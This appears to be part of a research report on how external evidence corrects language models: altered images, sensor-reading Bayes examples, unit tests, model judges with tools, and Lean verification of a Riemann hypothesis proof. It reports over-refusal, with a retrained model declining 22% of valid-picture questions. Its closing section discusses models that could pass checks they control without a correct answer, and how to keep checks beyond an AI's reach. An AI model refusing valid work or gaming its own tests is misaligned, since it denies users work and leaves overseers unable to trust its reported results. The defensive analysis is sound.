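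Training data also rarely contain questions with missing or unrelated pictures, so models don't learn to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, only on questions with the correct pictures. The share of blank or wrong pictures that it treated as valid evidence rose from 45% to 96%. When the training included blank and wrong pictures, with refusals as the correct answers, the share was 6%, but the model also refused to answer 22% of questions with valid pictures, up from 2%. The automatic judge that produced these figures tended to overcount failures, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat lower.

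Pictures can still help a model a great deal when the question reveals little about the answer. Ahmed and colleagues ran tests on ten subjects, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video, and supplying the picture raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points, depending on the subject.

### Scans and machine measurements

Sun and colleagues tested models on medical scans that contained a conflict. An MRI scanner can record the same slice of brain in several ways, each with its own pattern of light and dark. The researchers replaced the tumour region in one recording with the same region from another, so the tumour no longer matched the tissue around it. A model that relies on the scan's overall look will miss the mismatch. Across this task and four others that used everyday pictures, GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions. GPT-5 also failed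 on more than a fifth of the originals, so expectation can't explain all of its errors.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) studied measurements that reach a model as numbers. In one task, a model tried to speed up programs by changing how a compiler translated them for the processor. Its evidence came from processor counters, which give only indirect signs of why a program is slow. In the other, it adjusted a neural network's training and could see the error rate and related figures directly. In each round, the model gave an explanation, chose a change and received new measurements.

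| | Indirect counters | Direct measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The change improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| The explanation matched what the measurements then did | 41% | 90% |

In one run with indirect counters, the model gave the textbook explanation that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2% through all ten rounds, so the readings did not support the explanation.

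In a run with direct measurements, the model correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made the network unstable. But after the remedy it chose, the error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Accurate readings can therefore correct a model's beliefs without leading it to a good plan.

Chacón Sartori describes the two columns as a reversal, with a swing of 61 percentage points. Better explanations in the second task account for 49 of those points, and less successful actions for only 12. The tasks also differ in many other ways, including the number of available changes (12 and 24) and how much standard advice exists about each. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the study did not vary the quality of the measurements separately, so it can't show that better measurements caused either difference. The study also did not use instruments such as thermometers. The study described earlier,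 in which a model misjudged a temporary rise in temperature, is closer to that case.

### An overheating bearing or a broken sensor

In the altered-picture tests, the question is about the picture itself, so a model that can see it clearly has no reason to give the usual answer instead. When the question is about what an instrument measures, a model can have reason to doubt the reading, because the instrument may be broken.

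Suppose a pump bearing normally runs at 60 °C, and its sensor shows 140 °C. At any given check, the chance that the bearing is overheating is 1 in 1,000. If it is, the sensor shows a figure like this 95% of the time. If it isn't, a fault produces such a figure in 1 check out of 200. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.005, or 190, which raises the odds of overheating from 1:999 to about 1:5. The probability of overheating is then 16%, so the sensor is probably broken and it is right to doubt the reading.

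The answer changes with the sensor's record and with what else is known about the pump.

| Chance of overheating before the reading | Sensor gives a false alarm in 1 check out of 200 | In 1 check out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 in 100, after a report of leaking oil | 66% | 99% |

A doubtful sensor reading can still be worth acting on. If stopping the pump costs $5,000 and a destroyed bearing costs $100,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of overheating is above 5%, so at 16% the operator should stop the pump even though it is probably fine.

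Reading the same sensor again would hardly help, since a broken one is likely to show 140 °C again. A vibration sensor with its own wiring would help more. If it detects shaking in 80% of overheating bearings and 2% of healthy ones, and its faults are unrelated to those of the first sensor, a positive result multiplies the odds of overheating by 40, raising the probability from 16% to 88%.

The starting chance of 1 in 1,000 already accounts for how unusual the reading is. Anyone who also decides that the sensor must be unreliable because the figure is absurd has counted the same fact twice. Raising the assumed false alarm rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 for that reason would lower the probability of overheating to 2%, and the pump would keep running. Gemini 3 made this kind of mistake when it took an unexpected date as a sign of forgery. The false alarm rate should come from the sensor's maintenance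 history or from comparison with other instruments.

A controlled test would separately vary the reading, the model's expectation and the sensor's reliability. Researchers could give a model the same pump log with a reading of 60 °C or 140 °C, with or without the report of leaking oil, and with a maintenance record that shows many false alarms or few. The four percentages in the table are the correct answers for the higher reading. A model that isn't told the starting chances would have to supply its own, so the researchers would first ask for its estimate with no reading in the context. They would also ask it to repeat the reading, to check that it had read the number correctly.

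A model that gave the same answer regardless of the maintenance record would be ignoring the sensor's reliability. For a given sensor, the high reading should multiply the odds of overheating by the same amount with or without the leaking oil. If the reading raised the model's odds by a smaller factor when there was no leak to make overheating plausible, the model would be discounting the reading because it was unexpected. The test should also let the model stop the pump or leave it running, to show whether its actions match its estimate.

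## Checks carried out by a program outside the model

A calculator applies fixed rules to the numbers it receives, so it would still give 127 for 4 × 28 + 15 if every weight in the language model changed. Test suites and proof checkers also work independently of the model's weights. A test suite runs code and compares its output with the expected output, and a proof checker rejects a formal proof if any step breaks the rules of logic.

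Programs that check a model's answers from outside are the hardest case for the view that external inputs are only more of the same signal, because a verdict of "pass" or "fail" can go straight to a person, or to software that blocks the answer, without any model reading it. With a document or a picture, critics can point out that the model's weights determine how it interprets the input.

A program's verdict on a model's answer can be evidence because the model often can't determine by itself whether the answer is right. The verdict would add nothing for a reader with unlimited time to calculate, who would already know the result of every computation. If right answers always pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 100 when wrong answers pass 1% of the time, but only 2 when they pass half the time.

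### A failed test and a repair

Suppose a user asks a model to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and supplies two tests. The model's function sorts the list and returns the item just past the halfway point. For the list 3, 1, 2 it correctly returns 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, but the test expects 2.5, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two.

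The test program prints that the result should be 2.5 but was 3, and the software around the model adds this line to the context. The model then writes a new version that averages the middle two items when the list has an even length. The software runs both tests again, and both pass.

The model wrote the code and the repair, but the output of 3 came from running the code, and the expected value of 2.5 came from the user. If the model had written the tests and wrongly believed that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 was 3, the faulty function would have passed. Some errors show up even without an expected value. A misspelled variable name, for example, would have crashed the program.

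An error message helps only if the model can use it. *MultiFileTest* (2025) gave models the error messages from unit tests the models had written, and most of the closed models repaired the tests effectively. The open models did so unreliably, and some wrote instructions for fixing the tests instead of fixing them.

### Correction without outside feedback

A model can also review its answer with no tool at all. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Another study from 2023, *CRITIC*, let models check their drafts with outside tools. It improved their question answering and programming and made their output less toxic, according to Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for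 LLM-as-a-Judge?*

Stav and colleagues tested unaided review on newer models and found that its value depends on the task. One task used the kind of logic puzzle described earlier, which is much easier to check than to solve. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows how often four of the models were right before and after review, and what share of their right answers they gave up.

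| Model | Puzzles, before | Puzzles, after | Right answers given up | Expert questions, before | Expert questions, after | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 6% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 0% | 11% | 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | under 1% | 13.5% | 20% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 83% | under 1% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 52% |

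The question includes the puzzle's conditions, so a model reviewing a solution can compare it with text outside its memory. The study did not compare a review with a fresh second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

On the expert questions, the models changed more than half of their right answers, and their scores rose only because they had so many wrong answers to change. A model that is right on 10% of five-option questions would reach 22.5% by switching every answer to another option at random. These gains therefore don't show that the models could tell which of their answers were wrong. The review process also differed, since the models wrote a critique before revising their answers to the expert questions but not to the puzzles.

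In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) investigated why models overlook errors they can recognise. Tsui put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

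Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which seldom show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Much of the failure therefore seems to be learned behavior that training could change. Models trained to reason at length are exposed to far more such corrections.

The planted errors make self-correction look easier than it is, because the models could usually recognise them. When Tsui presented the models' own errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models missed the rest whether they were presented as their own or someone else's, so correcting those errors would probably take a better model or outside information.

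### Tools for model judges

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Findeis and colleagues let such judges search the web to check facts and run code to check programming and mathematics answers.

The tools helped most on difficult programming problems. Each of 310 pairs contained a correct solution and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured code that resembled what they would write themselves. Running the code raised one widely used judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%.

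On long factual answers, web search raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%. A GPT-4o judge with a more detailed prompt scored 78% without search and 80% with it, so much of the first gain was available without outside evidence. On difficult mathematics, the judge with the detailed prompt did better without tools than any judge did with them. On simple programming problems, where the stronger judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

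The web search relied on a model to decide whether the pages supported each fact. Even the code tool was only partly independent, because a model could write extra tests and summarise the results. But running the code corrected a bias that the judges shared with the faulty programs' author, and asking another similar model might not have corrected it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The slides for a talk called *Lean* illustrate this with odd numbers. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The kernel accepts a proof that 3 is odd if it uses k = 1, and rejects one that uses k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The result is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or a random number generator suggested the value of k.

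On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check. Alpöge also admitted to not yet having mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and so could not vouch for the proof from personal understanding either.

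The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have written it to suit Claude's proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

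Dozens of people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked from an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

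Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that having one computer check another's work is less circular than it sounds, because Lean's checker follows strict logical rules while Claude is statistical. It adds that separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Such precautions are necessary because Lean's kernel can contain serious errors. Its developers fixed one in July 2026 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

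When a check is this strict, the model's reliability hardly matters. Suppose only one in a hundred of a model's attempted proofs were valid, and the checkers wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a million. The odds that an accepted proof was valid would still be about 10,000 to 1. The people who certified the Riemann proof didn't need Claude to interpret the result, so the argument that everything passes through the same weights doesn't apply to their verdict.

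### Tests and theorems that the model writes

A model that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code tended to copy its faults. Their fault detection rate was 14%, significantly lower than for tests written independently. If this means that 86% of faulty programs pass, and correct programs always pass, then a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1/0.86, or about 1.16. That would raise a 50% chance of being correct to 54%.

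A model that writes the tests before the code can't copy the code's faults into them, but it can still bring the same misunderstanding of the task to the tests and the code. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) found that the tests most likely to expose errors are also those whose correct output is hardest for models to predict. In the median example, the list of four numbers is the more useful test, but a model is also more likely to write the wrong expected value for it.

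Correct code can also fail a wrong test, which can lead the model to break the code. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that models struggled to debug their solutions to basic problems when they relied on the results of running their own tests, because those results were biased.

With proof checkers, the corresponding risk is proving the wrong statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to some other complicated statement and prove that instead. Lean would correctly accept the proof. This is why the vetted statement in Mathlib mattered in November.

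A correct theorem can also come with a written argument that nobody has checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and Lean code to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two do not match. In one step, OpenAI's paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

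They reproduced the problem with a simple polynomial, p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The Lean proof established the theorem, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

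OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen also thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. The theorem is therefore proved, but mathematicians can't rely on the Lean check to support the paper's intermediate results.

A model may also run the wrong check or misunderstand a correct result. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 failed judgements and found that the judge had chosen the wrong tool in nine. A Lean project can compile without errors even if the build leaves out the file containing the main theorem. A file that states that 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it will also compile. A model that took "no errors" to mean "proved" would be wrong in both cases. Even when a model understands a verdict correctly, it may not use it. For example, models rejected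 a puzzle solution while checking it but adopted it while solving the puzzle.

### Agents with unreliable tools

An agent sees only text that is supposed to come from a tool, and that text may be wrong. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by keeping an agent's instructions, tools and working loop the same and changing only what the tools returned. The tools returned correct evidence in one condition, misleading evidence in another, and no evidence in the third, where the agent had to rely on what it already knew.

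The tasks were to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, to verify claims, and to solve arithmetic word problems with a calculator. Scores for the Wikipedia questions measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column uses the break-even formula from the earlier discussion of wrong hints to give the share of questions on which the tool must be right to do more good than harm. This assumes that the tool's results on each question are either all correct or all misleading.

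| Model and task | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claims | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with none. As with wrong hints, the tool had to be more reliable to help the more knowledgeable model. All of these models are much less capable than current ones, and the calculator result comes from a small pilot with one model.

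The agents may have scored low without believing the misleading evidence. In the main test, the search tool returned paragraphs from the wrong pages, and an agent that reported finding no answer would also have scored close to zero. That would be honest, although less useful than answering from memory. The calculator result is harder to explain this way, because the agent could have worked out the sums itself, as it did about half the time without the tool.

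Persistent errors did far more harm than temporary ones. When Qwen2.5-7B received misleading evidence at first but could obtain correct evidence later, it scored 39.1 on the Wikipedia questions, not far below the 44.8 it scored with correct evidence throughout. Telling agents to be sceptical helped only a little. Rejecting bad evidence helps only when the model has a good answer of its own, and people often give a model tools precisely because it lacks one.

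### What has to stay outside the model

Lean's developers have a detailed procedure for checking a proof whose author may be trying to deceive. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed proofs written by AI in this category. A trusted person first writes a file that states the theorem without proving it, and the untrusted author then submits a proof. A program called comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, confirms that the theorem's statement is unchanged and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and has several kernels check it.

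Under this procedure, the model can find the proof by any method, but it doesn't control the definition of success, the program that applies it, the choice of what to check, or the report of the result. If it controlled any of these, it might be able to pass without a correct answer. People still have to trust that the logic is sound, that the isolation works, that the kernels don't all share a bug, and that the statement means what its author intended. Lean can't confirm the last of these, but a mathematician can by reading a short statement and its definitions instead of millions of lines of proof.

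The same arrangement works for ordinary code, though it gives a weaker guarantee. The user writes, or at least checks, the expected outputs and keeps the tests where the model can't edit them. Separate software runs the tests on the final version and sends the result directly to the user. The guarantee is weaker because a theorem about the median function could cover every possible list, while the two tests cover only two lists. A function that returned 2 for the first list, 2.5 for the second and nonsense for everything else would pass both, so the user should also keep some tests that the model never sees.
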